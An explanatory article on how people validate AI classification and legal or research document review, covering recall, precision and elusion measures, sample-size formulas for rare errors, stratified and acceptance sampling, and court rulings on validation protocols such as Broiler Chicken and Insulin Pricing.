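# Human validation of AI classification and document review, and how it comes to be skipped

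## What does it mean to validate an AI's classifications?

Classification means assigning each item in a collection, such as a record, image or text, to one of a set of categories. An employer sorts job applications into those worth an interview and the rest, and a political scientist codes news reports by the type of protest they describe. Document review is the classification of a large collection of documents, for example by whether they are relevant to a question, sensitive, legally privileged or eligible for a study. Organisations now give much of this work to artificial intelligence (AI). In human validation, people compare the AI's labels with an independent standard, usually labels that knowledgeable people have given to the same items, and measure how often the AI was right.

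In a lawsuit, each side may have to search its own files and hand over whatever is relevant to the dispute. The way lawyers do this has changed in stages. *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, by Keeling, Mangum and colleagues, describes teams of attorneys who spent months reading paper in warehouses, up to the 1990s. Digital collections and keyword searches followed in the early 2000s, and technology-assisted review (TAR) in the 2010s. EDRM/Duke Law's *Technology Assisted Review (TAR) Guidelines* (2019), which more than 50 practitioners helped to draft, describes how TAR works. A reviewer codes some documents as relevant or not, and the software works out which combinations of terms tend to occur in each group. It then categorises or ranks the unread documents by likely relevance.

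### How a language model labels a document

A large language model (LLM) can label documents without first learning from a reviewer's decisions. *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (2026) explains that an LLM is a neural network that developers train on huge quantities of text to predict how a text continues, and often train further to follow instructions. To classify a document, the user writes a prompt containing the categories, the document and a request for an answer. The prompt may include a few documents with their correct labels (a "few-shot" prompt) or none ("zero-shot").

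*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a document classification benchmark, prints its zero-shot prompts in full. Each prompt gives the model a role, lists sixteen categories, asks for only a category name in a fixed machine-readable format, and ends with the text of the document. A program then matches the reply against the sixteen names, and a reply that names none of them counts as an error.

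Commercial tools work in much the same way. In Relativity's *aiR for Review*, lawyers write instructions and the software sends the documents to an LLM one at a time. The LLM returns a recommendation with reasons and citations, and does not learn from one document to the next. *Beyond the Bar* compares a prompt to the review protocol that senior attorneys write for human reviewers, which may be dozens of pages long.

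We can be less certain that an LLM follows its instructions. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* by shuffling the definitions among the category names, so that "rally", for example, carried the definition of another kind of protest. When the open model Mistral-7B classified news reports of protests, it gave the label that the shuffled definitions required for about 11% of documents and the original label for 56%. Mistral-7B is far smaller than the leading models of 2026, so the figures may not apply to them, but the experiment shows that a model can produce correct labels without applying the written rule.

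An LLM's labels also depend on how the task is set up. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven LLMs label the same 3,000 tweets under 12 task designs, which differed in details such as whether the tweets were presented one at a time or in batches of six. Most of the models gave nearly the same labels when the researchers repeated a run unchanged. Across all combinations of model and design, however, the share of tweets labelled as hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0%. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) reports that even rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can change the labels. Consistent output is therefore weak evidence of correct output, and the user has to measure correctness separately.

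### The four outcomes and the basic measures

Suppose an AI reviews 100,000 documents and marks 4,000 as relevant, of which only 3,000 actually are. The other 96,000 form the discard set (lawyers also say "null set"), the documents that the AI set aside and nobody is due to read. They include 600 relevant documents that the AI missed.

| | Truly relevant | Truly irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
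| AI marked relevant | 3,000 (true positives) | 1,000 (false positives) | 4,000 |
| AI discarded | 600 (false negatives) | 95,400 (true negatives) | 96,000 |
| Total | 3,600 | 96,400 | 100,000 |

All the usual measures come from these four counts.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of the whole collection that is truly relevant | 3,600 of 100,000 = 3.6% |
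| Precision | Share of the items marked relevant that truly are | 3,000 of 4,000 = 75% |
| Recall | Share of all truly relevant items that the process found | 3,000 of 3,600 = 83% |
| Elusion rate | Share of the discard set that is in fact relevant | 600 of 96,000 = 0.6% |
| Accuracy | Share of all labels that are right | 98,400 of 100,000 = 98.4% |

A program that labelled every document irrelevant, without reading any, would be 96.4% accurate, because 96,400 of the documents are irrelevant. An accuracy of 98.4% is only two percentage points better. *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2020) makes the same point with a "vacuous" review that finds nothing in a collection where 1% of the documents are relevant, and is 99% accurate.

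This has happened with real models. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd, 2025) re-examines a test in which 18 LLMs screened titles and abstracts for systematic reviews (studies that try to gather all the research on a question). In one review, gemma:7b had an accuracy of 96.17% but found none of the 172 relevant articles. The model llama3.1:8b found 82 of them but had a lower accuracy, 91.80%, so choosing between the two by accuracy would have favored gemma:7b.

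The elusion rate can be misread in a similar way. In the example it is 0.6%, but the 600 missed documents are one in six of all the relevant ones. The program that discards everything would have an elusion rate of 3.6%, which also looks small. Grossman and Cormack consider the rate uninformative by itself. Multiplying it by the size of the discard set gives the number of missed documents, which a reviewer can compare with the number found.

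High precision does not imply high recall. Grossman and Cormack cite a 1985 experiment by David Blair and M. E. Maron, in which lawyers and paralegals searched the files on a train accident until they believed they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents. Precision averaged 79% and recall 20%. The searchers could see that most of the documents they retrieved were relevant, but not how many relevant documents they had missed.

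A reviewer or tool that interprets relevance broadly will find more of the relevant documents but also mark more irrelevant ones, so recall usually rises as precision falls. The right balance depends on how much harm each kind of error does. In a systematic review, a false positive wastes some reading time, while a missed study may never be found. Madeyski and colleagues propose weighting a miss ten times as heavily as a false positive, unless the people concerned have reason to choose another ratio. With that weighting, the AI in the example has a weighted error total of 7,000 (600 × 10 + 1,000), compared with 36,000 for the program that discards everything.

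Prevalence affects precision even when the AI does not change. Suppose only 360 of the 100,000 documents were relevant and the AI made both kinds of error at the same rates as before. It would find 300 of the 360, so recall would stay at 83%, but it would also wrongly mark about 1,034 others. Precision would fall from 75% to about 22%, while accuracy would rise slightly, to 98.9%. *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) reports a similar case, in which a model screened 8,277 studies, very few of them eligible, with a recall of 91.18% and a precision of 2.69%. People would have to read about 37 marked studies for each eligible one.

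For these reasons, Madeyski and colleagues want evaluators to publish all four counts, so that readers can calculate any measure they need. Only 7 of the 29 papers they examined did so. They also ask evaluators to count as positive any item that the LLM fails to classify, because in a real review it would go to a person for a decision. Some studies leave such items out.

In a real collection, unlike in the example, nobody knows which documents are truly relevant, so a person labels a random sample from both the marked and the discarded documents. This is preferably done by blind review, meaning that the person doesn't see what the AI or an earlier reviewer decided. The rarer the relevant documents, the larger the sample has to be. The person's judgments serve as the reference labels. Qualified people disagree about relevance, so every recall figure depends on who supplied the labels.

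### Testing a system, reviewing outputs and auditing results

People use the word "validation" for different activities. Relativity advises its customers to develop their instructions on a small set of documents, "validate" them on a slightly larger set by comparing the results with senior reviewers' decisions, and then run them on the whole collection. Grossman and Cormack call testing a tool before use "vetting", and use "validation" only for measuring the result of a particular review after it is finished.

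A test before use estimates how well a system is likely to perform from its results on other material, and that estimate may not hold. Keeling and colleagues tested aiR for Review on 1,600 documents from a past legal matter and obtained a recall of 89% and a precision of 85%. *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* (Cormack and Grossman, 2026) analysed another test of the same product, on 45,004 documents from an archive of the opioid industry. Recall was almost the same, at 87.7%, but precision was 28.6%. A firm that relied on the earlier result would have expected about one in seven of the documents marked relevant to be wrongly marked, but the actual figure would have been about five in seven. The two tests used different documents and different people to judge them, and any test will differ from the later job in the same ways.

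Reviewing individual outputs is a separate task, in which a person looks at the label on a particular document or application and keeps or changes it. This corrects errors but measures performance only on the items the person sees. The EDRM/Duke Law guidelines mention software that tracks how many of the computer's labels are overturned by human reviewers. In the example, a careful reviewer of the 4,000 marked documents would overturn 1,000 labels, and would learn the AI's precision but nothing about the 600 documents it missed.

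An audit afterwards samples the finished output to estimate error rates for the whole. It corrects few labels directly, since most items are outside the sample, though the team may redo the work if the result is bad. Grossman and Cormack consider testing beforehand and measuring afterwards equally necessary. They compare them to surgery, where the method should have a record of success with similar patients and each patient still needs tests after the operation. An organisation that has done one of these checks can easily give the impression of having done another. For example, an employer can truthfully say it "validated" its screening tool even if nobody has looked at a single rejected application.

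### Which items a person reads

In some workflows a person reads every item and confirms or corrects each label. Only this arrangement gives people the chance to catch all 1,000 false positives and all 600 false negatives. It also means reading 100,000 documents, which removes most of the saving that led the organisation to use AI.

Other workflows have a person read a sample. In *Between the Commits* (2026), a study of a software project in which AI wrote all the code, two LLMs sorted several hundred instructions by purpose. A researcher then independently labelled 55 of them, five from each category with at least 25 instructions. The researcher's agreement with the two LLMs was 0.71 and 0.72 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A sample like this helps assess the labels as a group, but it doesn't correct errors in the items the person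 didn't read.

In TAR, people typically read only the documents that the software flags. They can remove the 1,000 false positives, but they never see the 600 relevant documents it missed, so recall cannot rise above 83%. It may well fall, because reviewers also reject some relevant documents. If they recognised 70% of the relevant documents they read, recall for the whole process would be 70% of 83%, or 58%.

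Cormack and Grossman found a drop of this size in the opioid documents. They call a process "filtered" if human reviewers have the final say on the documents that the software identified, and "unfiltered" if the software's label is final. Unfiltered, aiR for Review had a recall of 88%. When junior contract lawyers had the final say, recall fell to 59.5%, measured against a subject-matter expert's judgments. The lawyers had rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant, though Cormack and Grossman do not assume that the expert was always right.

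### When validation counts as skipped

Validation is skipped when the people who rely on a result believe that a person checked it, but no person really did. The organisation may have omitted the check, or kept it in name only, which is known as rubber-stamping. A reviewer who approves the 4,000 marked documents in an hour spends an average of less than a second on each. The organisation may also have given the check to another machine, for example by having a second LLM confirm the first one's labels and calling this "quality review" in the report to the client.

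Under this definition, a check has been skipped only if someone mistakenly believes it was done. A law firm that has a lawyer read 500 of the 4,000 documents and says so has not skipped a check, but one that lets the court assume lawyers read all 4,000 has skipped the check on the other 3,500. Courts and opposing parties now ask for more verification of AI-driven review, and *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, supports these requests. But courts and opposing parties are unlikely to ask for a check that they believe has already been done.

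Full automation is different when an organisation openly discloses it. In an unfiltered review, the software alone may decide which of the marked documents go to the other side. The process may perform well or badly, but an opponent who knows that no lawyer read the documents can object or ask for a person to read a sample of the discard set.

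## How many outputs must be checked, and which ones?

How much an opponent can learn from a sample of the discard set depends on the sample's size and how it was chosen, as with any check that covers only part of a collection. A person who checks 50 labels and finds two wrong has found an error rate of 4%, but the next 50 might contain no errors or five. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range of plausible values for the true rate. If many people drew random samples from the same collection and each calculated a 95% confidence interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

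### The margin of error

For proportions that are not close to 0 or 1, the interval is the observed proportion plus or minus a margin of error:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the observed proportion, n is the number of items in the random sample, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. Solving for n gives the sample size for a chosen margin:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / margin²

The product p(1 − p) is largest when p is 0.5, so someone who doesn't know the true proportion should assume 0.5. For a margin of 5 percentage points, n is 3.8416 × 0.25 / 0.0025, which rounds up to 385. Halving the margin to 2.5 points takes about four times as many items, 1,537. The size of the collection hardly matters once it is much larger than the sample, so 385 items give almost the same margin for 10 million documents as for 100,000.

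In the earlier example, a person who read 385 of the 4,000 marked documents would find about 289 relevant ones and could report a precision of 75%, plus or minus 4 points.

Many checks are smaller than this, even in published research. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) examined publications that introduced datasets, mostly labelled by people. Only 18% of those with human labels reported an error rate, and the median check covered 200 items. Most of the resulting confidence intervals were too wide for the estimates to be of much use. Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) calculate in *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* that if 5% of a batch of 1,000 labels are wrong, a check of 100 has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, so the estimate could be as low as 1% or as high as 9%.

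### When errors are rare

The simple formula is unreliable for small proportions, which are the ones that matter in a discard set. Suppose a person reads 300 discarded documents and finds one relevant. The observed elusion rate is 0.33% and the formula gives a margin of 0.65 points, so the interval runs from −0.3% to 1.0%, although a negative rate is impossible. If the person finds no relevant documents, the formula gives a margin of zero, which wrongly implies that the whole discard set is certain to contain none.

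Klie and colleagues advise strongly against this interval, known as the Wald interval, when the proportion is near 0 or 1, because it contains the true rate less often than it should. They recommend the exact interval that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. If the true rate were at the upper limit of this interval, only 2.5% of samples would contain the observed number of errors or fewer, and if it were at the lower limit, only 2.5% would contain that number or more. For one relevant document in 300, the exact interval runs from about 0.01% to 1.8%.

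The Wilson interval is easier to calculate than the exact interval and gives 0.06% to 1.9% here. It includes every rate within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from the rate being tested rather than the observed one. The exact interval tends to be wider than necessary, while the Wilson interval can be slightly too narrow for some rates. Either is adequate for most purposes. In a discard set of 96,000, the exact interval corresponds to between fewer than ten and nearly 1,800 missed documents.

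### What a clean sample shows

If the person finds no relevant documents at all, there is a short way to calculate the upper limit. Let p be the share of the discard set that is relevant. One randomly chosen document is irrelevant with probability 1 − p, and n of them are all irrelevant with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean sample 5% of the time satisfies:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

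n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which is called the "rule of three". If a sample of n items contains no errors, the error rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence.

Medical researchers use the rule for side effects that did not appear in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than 30 people and warns against concluding from "zero events" that a treatment is harmless. Ahmadia and colleagues apply it to discard sets, where a sample of 150 with no relevant documents indicates an elusion rate below 2%, and a sample of 300 with none indicates a rate below 1%.

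In the example, 600 of the 96,000 discarded documents are relevant, or 0.625%. The chance that a random sample of 300 contains none of them is (1 − 0.00625)³⁰⁰, or about 15%. If a sample of that size contains no relevant documents, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or about 950 missed documents, and recall could be as low as 3,000 out of 3,950, or 76%. A lawyer could truthfully report that the sample contained no missed documents, and a judge might wrongly conclude that the AI had found nearly everything.

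To support a claim of at least 90% recall, the team would have to show that the AI missed no more than 333 documents. That requires checking a sample of about 860 documents and finding no misses. Since the AI missed 600, a sample of that size would almost certainly include at least one of them, and the claim would rightly fail.

The rule also assumes that the team draws one sample and reports it, whatever it contains. If the team instead draws another 300 documents whenever a sample contains a relevant one, and reports the first clean sample, it has a 39% chance of getting one within three attempts. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that repeatedly checking an ordinary statistical test as results come in can greatly inflate the risk of a false conclusion. Special methods allow for this, but the formulas above do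 not.

### Why recall takes so many documents

Recall is the share of relevant documents that the review finds, so irrelevant documents in the sample don't help to estimate it. For recall, the figure of 385 is the number of relevant documents needed in the sample, not the total sample size. Ahmadia and colleagues note that lawyers commonly misunderstand this. At a prevalence of 3.6%, a person must read about 10,700 random documents (385 / 0.036) to get 385 relevant ones.

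A team that expects recall to be about 83% can plan for a smaller sample, because p(1 − p) is smaller at 83% than at 50%. It would need to sample about 5,900 documents to find about 214 relevant ones. If recall turns out lower than expected, the margin of error will be wider than planned.

Ahmadia and colleagues say that about 1,000 random documents are usually enough to test an LLM's instructions, provided that relevant documents are common enough. In the example they are too rare, because a sample of 1,000 would contain only about 36. If the AI had found 30 of these, the Wilson interval for recall would run from 68% to 92%.

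The article also gives a larger example, a collection of 500,000 documents in which an early sample suggests 10,000 are relevant. Reviewers read 1,500 documents from the discard set and find 10 relevant ones. Estimated recall is 67%, with an interval from 41% to 83%. The calculation treats the total of 10,000 as known, but that figure also came from a sample, so the real uncertainty is greater. Ahmadia and colleagues, three of whom work for the software vendor Relativity, attribute the wide interval to low prevalence rather than poor sampling. They are right about the cause, but a court would still not know whether the search had found most of the relevant documents or fewer than half.

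### Sampling each group separately

A stratified sample can reduce the number of documents the team has to read. The team divides the collection into groups, or strata, and draws a random sample from each. It can draw more documents from the groups where the uncertainty is greatest, as long as it weights each group's results by that group's share of the collection.

Suppose a person reads 400 of the 4,000 marked documents and 4,800 of the 96,000 discarded ones.

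| Group | Size | Documents read | Relevant in sample | Each stands for | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked relevant | 4,000 | 400 | 300 | 10 | 3,000 |
| Discarded | 96,000 | 4,800 | 30 | 20 | 600 |

Estimated recall is 3,000 / (3,000 + 600), or 83%, with a margin of error of about 5 points. If the person pooled the samples without weighting them, recall would appear to be 300 out of 330, or 91%.

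This design requires 5,200 documents, compared with about 5,900 for a simple random sample with the same margin. The reduction is modest because most of the uncertainty comes from the discard set, where relevant documents are rare however the team divides the collection. The team can reduce the sample further if the software can identify the part of the discard set where misses are likely. If 6,000 of the discarded documents were borderline and contained 480 of the 600 misses, the team could read 400 marked documents, 600 borderline ones and 1,500 of the remaining 90,000 discarded documents, and get about the same margin from 2,500 documents.

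That figure is somewhat optimistic. The 1,500 documents would contain about two relevant ones, each standing for 60, and an exact interval would put the number missed in that group anywhere between about 15 and 430. Stratifying also makes the calculation harder to explain. Ahmadia and colleagues consider a simple random sample sufficient for most lawsuits and reserve strata for cases in which there is a specific reason to expect differences between groups. (Courts sometimes order a particular sampling design.)

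### Choosing which items to read

All these calculations depend on random selection. In practice people often choose items in other ways, and each way leaves different errors undetected.

| Items that a person reads | What the result can estimate | Errors that may go undetected |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the whole collection | Recall, precision and elusion, with intervals | Rare errors and errors in small groups, if the sample is small |
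| Convenient spot check, such as the newest files | Nothing beyond the items read | Errors in any kind of item that the checker did not open |
| Items on which the AI reported low confidence | The error rate among those items | Errors that the AI made with high confidence |
| Items that the AI flagged as relevant | Precision | Every relevant item that the AI discarded |

Spot checks can reveal faults. A lawyer who knows that an important meeting took place in March can look for the emails about it, and if the AI discarded them, it made a mistake. Zhou and colleagues describe similar habits among AI developers, who often assemble 10 to 50 test cases, choosing new ones based on earlier results. A failure on such a case is evidence of a fault, but success on all of them doesn't show that the system is reliable. Hand-picked cases also can't be used to estimate average accuracy.

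Checking low-confidence items is an efficient way to correct some errors. In *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026), an AI agent labelled 1,220 records about software and reported low confidence in 38 of its labels. Human auditors removed 31 of the 38. In the 25 records added to the audit because of low confidence, the auditors removed 25 labels and added only 2. Across the whole audit, however, the agent left out labels more often than it assigned wrong ones. A team that checked only low-confidence labels would have wrongly concluded that the agent labelled too freely.

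Klie and colleagues likewise distinguish between finding errors and estimating how many there are. Programs that look for suspicious labels help find errors, but the labels they flag are not representative of the rest, so the researchers still consider random sampling the best way to estimate an error rate. An organisation can do both if it keeps the results separate. It can also group outputs by the AI's confidence, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) does in its simulated audits, and draw a random sample from each group, including the one in which the AI was most confident.

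### Errors that cluster in a subgroup

A random sample may give a good estimate of the overall error rate and still miss a serious failure in one part of the collection. Suppose that 1,000 of the 96,000 discarded documents are scanned handwritten notes, and that 300 of these notes are relevant. A random sample of 300 discarded documents would include about three notes, and there is a 39% chance that it would include no relevant ones. Finding three irrelevant notes would show almost nothing, because that would happen one time in twenty even if 63% of the notes were relevant. If a person read a random sample of 100 notes, about 30 would be relevant and the failure would be obvious.

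Zhou and colleagues tested their methods on a real case of this kind. An LLM labeled 81 clinical notes for 28 categories of information about patients' social circumstances, such as housing and substance use. It agreed with human annotators in 88% of 2,268 comparisons, but agreement in individual categories ranged from 58% to 100%. A hospital that knew only the overall figure might rely on the labels in a category where more than two in five were wrong.

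In research, clustered errors can also create false findings. If an LLM misses more protests in rural newspapers than in urban ones, rural areas will seem to have fewer protests than they do, even when most labels are right. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, warn that a model with 95% accuracy can distort a statistical analysis if its errors are related to the variables under study.

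Each subgroup that matters therefore needs its own sample. The rule of three also applies within a subgroup, provided n counts only people or documents from that subgroup. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use in drug safety for particular ages and sexes. The number of checks soon becomes large. To estimate accuracy within 5 points in each of 28 categories, people might have to check 385 labels per category, or 10,780 in all. Most organisations will have to decide in advance which groups are most at risk, for example applicants with foreign qualifications or documents in a second language, and they may overlook some.

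Clustering also makes a sample less informative than an independent sample of the same size. The formulas are for independent items, but emails in one conversation tend to be relevant or irrelevant together, and an AI is likely to repeat the same mistake on all of them. If a person reads 30 conversations of ten emails each, and the correlation between errors in a conversation is 0.5, the 300 emails carry about as much information as 55 independent ones. Klie and colleagues therefore recommend sampling larger units, such as whole sentences or images instead of the individual labels within them.

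### Acceptance sampling

Sometimes the team only needs to decide whether a batch of labels is good enough to use, not estimate an error rate. Manufacturers have long made such decisions by acceptance sampling, which the US military used for equipment deliveries. An inspector examines a random sample from each batch and rejects the whole batch if the sample contains more than a set number of defects.

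The user of the batch chooses an acceptable error rate, an unacceptable error rate, and two risks. The "producer's risk" is the probability of rejecting a batch whose error rate is acceptable, and the "consumer's risk" is that of accepting a batch whose error rate is unacceptable. These four numbers determine how many items to inspect and how many errors to allow. In one plan that Klie and colleagues calculate, the acceptable rate is 1%, the unacceptable rate is 3%, the producer's risk is 1%, and the consumer's risk is 10%. For a batch of 1,000 labels, a person inspects 428 and accepts the batch if no more than eight are wrong.

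The inspector can save work by examining items one at a time and stopping as soon as the result is clear. Klie and colleagues tried this on CoNLL 2003, a collection of sentences in which people had labelled names. Of these sentences, 6.4% contained an error. The one-at-a-time plan needed about 92 sentences on average to reach a decision, while the fixed-size plan needed 585 and an interval estimate at least 803. The saving was smaller for a set of film reviews with an error rate of 2%, which lay between the acceptable and unacceptable rates. The one-at-a-time plan needed 462 reviews on average, and the fixed-size plan needed 682.

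Much of this applies to AI labels. The team has to set its standard before it sees the results, and it can divide a long job into batches and stop early if one fails. But a document review should not count every error equally, as a factory usually does with defects. The program mentioned earlier, which discards everything, has an overall error rate of only 3.6%. That falls between the 2% and 5% limits of a more relaxed plan that Klie and colleagues also offer, so the program could pass.

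Applying the plan to the discard set alone solves this. Suppose the team wants to accept a discard set 95% of the time if 0.2% of it is relevant (a recall of 94% in the example), but only 10% of the time if 0.6% is relevant (a recall of 84%). It would have to read about 1,960 discarded documents and accept the set if no more than seven were relevant. That is far fewer than the 4,800 documents in the two-group sample, but the team learns only whether the discard set passed.

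Passing does not guarantee that the labels are correct. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026), which links acceptance sampling to the checking of AI-generated documents, describes a partial check as evidence about the whole, not a certificate. The strength of that evidence depends partly on how often the process produces bad batches. If most batches are bad, many will still pass under a plan with a 10% consumer's risk.

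### When a validation result expires

A sample measures the labels that one configuration of a system gave to one collection. Ahmadia and colleagues advise considering a new validation if the prompt changes, the provider updates the model, or the documents change substantially. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that even modest changes can matter.

A model's labels can change slightly between runs on the same texts. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) ran several open models ten times on the same texts and counted the texts whose label changed at least once. For GPT-OSS-20B, the label changed on 11% of the texts on which human annotators agreed and 41% of those on which they disagreed. For Qwen2.5-14B, the figures were 1% and 6%. An organisation should keep the labels it validated, since running the same model again may produce slightly different ones.

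Changing the task design or the model alters the labels more than repeating a run does. In the tweet experiment by Reiter and colleagues, median agreement (kappa) was 0.91 between repeated runs, but 0.76 when the task design changed. Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-5.4 reduced the share of tweets labelled as hate speech from 39.8% to 18.6%. The margin of error for this share was 1.7 points when it covered only sampling error, and 17.7 points when it also covered variation between runs, designs and models.

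Labelling more tweets with the same setup would not reduce that extra uncertainty. Comparing the labels with human judgments shows how well one setup performs, but not how well another would. In a preliminary draft, Camuffo and colleagues report that changes such as rewording the prompt or switching models moved results by 12 to 85 percentage points in tasks typical of business strategy research.

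The user may not know that the model has changed. *OLAF* (2025), a proposed framework for labelling with LLMs, notes that providers' updates can alter a model's behaviour while its name stays the same. Reiter and colleagues collected all their labels in one period, so their figures do not measure this kind of change. A team can check for it by relabelling a fixed set of documents at intervals. If some labels change, a person should read those documents first. In the example, a change in even 1% of labels would affect 1,000 documents. If all of them were relevant ones that the AI had previously found, recall would fall from 83% to 56%.

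New kinds of document are harder to detect this way, because the fixed set doesn't contain them. If a lawsuit expands from emails to chat messages, or an employer advertises a different job, the team needs a sample of the new material. Lawyers' understanding of what is relevant may also change during a case, which makes the earlier human judgments out of date as well as the AI's.

A validation sample can also lose its value when a team uses the errors in it to rewrite the prompt, because the new prompt will probably do better on those documents than on others. Ahmadia and colleagues therefore want the validation sample kept separate from the documents used to develop the prompt, and they advise validating again after any correction. Each time, the team has to draw a fresh random sample and have people read it.

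## How is AI document review validated in lawsuits and systematic reviews?

Lawyers preparing for trial and researchers writing systematic reviews both search large collections for a small number of relevant documents, and both read samples to estimate how many they missed. Lawyers have to satisfy the opposing side and possibly a judge, while researchers have to satisfy editors and readers.

In US civil cases, lawyers call the exchange of documents discovery. A document that falls within the other side's request is "responsive", which in practice means much the same as relevant. The producing party, which searches its own files, usually chooses the search method. The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure require its lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry and limit the search to what is proportional to the needs of the case. As Ahmadia and colleagues point out, the rules do not define a successful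 search, and federal courts have rarely done so in general terms.

### From Da Silva Moore to language models

Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, wrote the first judicial opinion approving TAR in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012). *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (Toal, Chepiga and Gotler, 2026) reports that many lawyers doubted at the time that courts would accept the method. Peck assured them that they no longer had to worry about being the "guinea pig". In 2015 the same court set out a validation protocol in *Rio Tinto v. Vale* for determining whether each side's production was adequate.

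There was no comparable ruling on LLMs in January 2026, when two lawyers at Winston & Strawn predicted in LegalTech News' *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (2026) that people would continue to make the relevance decisions on outgoing documents that year. But in July, a federal court in California let LinkedIn use an LLM for its final relevance decisions. The court did not say how to measure an LLM's errors or how much validation is enough, so the older disputes about TAR are still the best guide to those questions.

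### Sampling the discard set or the whole collection

The main dispute concerns TAR 2.0, or continuous active learning. It is probably the most widely used technology for large reviews, according to *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article published by ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists. The software ranks documents by likely relevance, and reviewers read those at the top and code them as relevant or not relevant. Their decisions train the software, which then re-ranks the rest. The team stops when new batches contain few relevant documents. By then, reviewers have coded some documents relevant and others not relevant, and have left the rest unread.

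In an elusion-only validation, the team samples only the unread documents. It assumes that people correctly coded every document they read, and calculates:

recall = coded relevant / (coded relevant + estimated relevant among the unread)

In a full-population validation, the team samples all three groups, including the documents people have already coded. ACEDS illustrates the difference with an invented review of 5 million documents.

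| Group | Documents | Sample | Relevant in sample | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coded relevant by people | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| Coded not relevant by people | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
| Unread | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |
| Total | 5,000,000 | 3,000 | 690 | 605,000 |

The elusion-only estimate of recall is 250,000 / (250,000 + 80,000), or 76%. The full-population estimate is 225,000 / 605,000, or 37%. (The article's table misprints the total as 530,000, but its text uses the correct figure.) Nearly all of the difference comes from the 300,000 relevant documents that people read and rejected, which the elusion-only formula leaves out. Correcting only for the 25,000 documents that people wrongly coded relevant would lower the estimate from 76% to 74%.

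A larger elusion sample would not solve the problem. The sample of 2,000 gives the elusion-only estimate a 95% interval of roughly 71% to 82%, which looks acceptable but is far above 37%. The interval accounts for sampling chance, but not for errors in documents the team never sampled. If the team reads another 1,000 documents from the other two groups, the interval becomes about 35% to 40%.

In the example, people wrongly rejected 40% of the documents they coded not relevant, which is extreme. A much smaller proportion would still matter because the group is so large. If only 4% of the 750,000 were relevant, recall would be 67%.

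Full-population sampling also makes blind review easier. Reviewers of an elusion sample know that the software ranked every document in it as unlikely to be relevant, and ACEDS warns that this knowledge can bias them. If the team mixes documents from all three groups, reviewers can't tell how a particular document was coded.

A producing party may still prefer the elusion-only method because it requires less reading and doesn't reopen decisions lawyers have already made. Some judges have also found elusion tests useful, and Ahmadia and colleagues cite *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt* (2018) and *Deal Genius v. O2COOL* (2023) as examples.

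### What courts have ordered

The best-known alternative comes from *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018). Maura Grossman, who co-wrote *Vetting and Validation*, was the special master, an expert the court appoints to handle technical matters. Her protocol required samples of 500 documents coded relevant, 500 coded not relevant and 2,000 unread, the same sizes as in the ACEDS example.

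In *In re Insulin Pricing Litigation* (2025), the court had to choose between this protocol and an elusion-based one. Express Scripts, a defendant, wanted the validation to exclude documents that had gone through its quality control, according to eDiscovery Today (2025). The plaintiffs also complained that the company had not set a stopping rule or target metrics in advance, as Exterro reports. Magistrate Judge Singh was reluctant to impose the plaintiffs' method on a producing party, but found that Express Scripts had not shown its own method to be reasonable. The judge wrote that the company's method might lead to "opaque and potentially unreliable recall calculations" and ordered sampling from the full population, as in *Broiler Chicken*. The judge decided the matter "on this limited record", so a company with better evidence might still persuade a court to accept an elusion-only test.

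In the federal litigation over sexual assaults on Uber passengers, the two sides disagreed about most steps of technology-assisted review. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 9* (2024) settled many of these disputes. Uber had proposed to stop and validate after two "reasonably sized" batches in which no more than 10% of documents were relevant. The court considered this too vague and adopted the plaintiffs' version, which required consecutive batches containing at least 1,000 documents in total. It also ordered Uber to disclose recall, prevalence and the numbers used to calculate them.

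A stopping rule like this depends on the reviewers' accuracy. If 15% of the documents in a batch are relevant but the reviewers recognise only 60% of those, they will record a rate of 9% and the team will stop too early.

The plaintiffs also wanted their own reviewers to read the validation sample blind, and further talks if recall fell below 80%. Uber argued that no TAR method was likely to reach that level. According to Ahmadia and colleagues, the court declined to set a percentage. ACEDS reports that a later order rejected Uber's plan to validate by elusion alone and required the *Broiler Chicken* samples, but the docket number it cites belongs to the insulin case.

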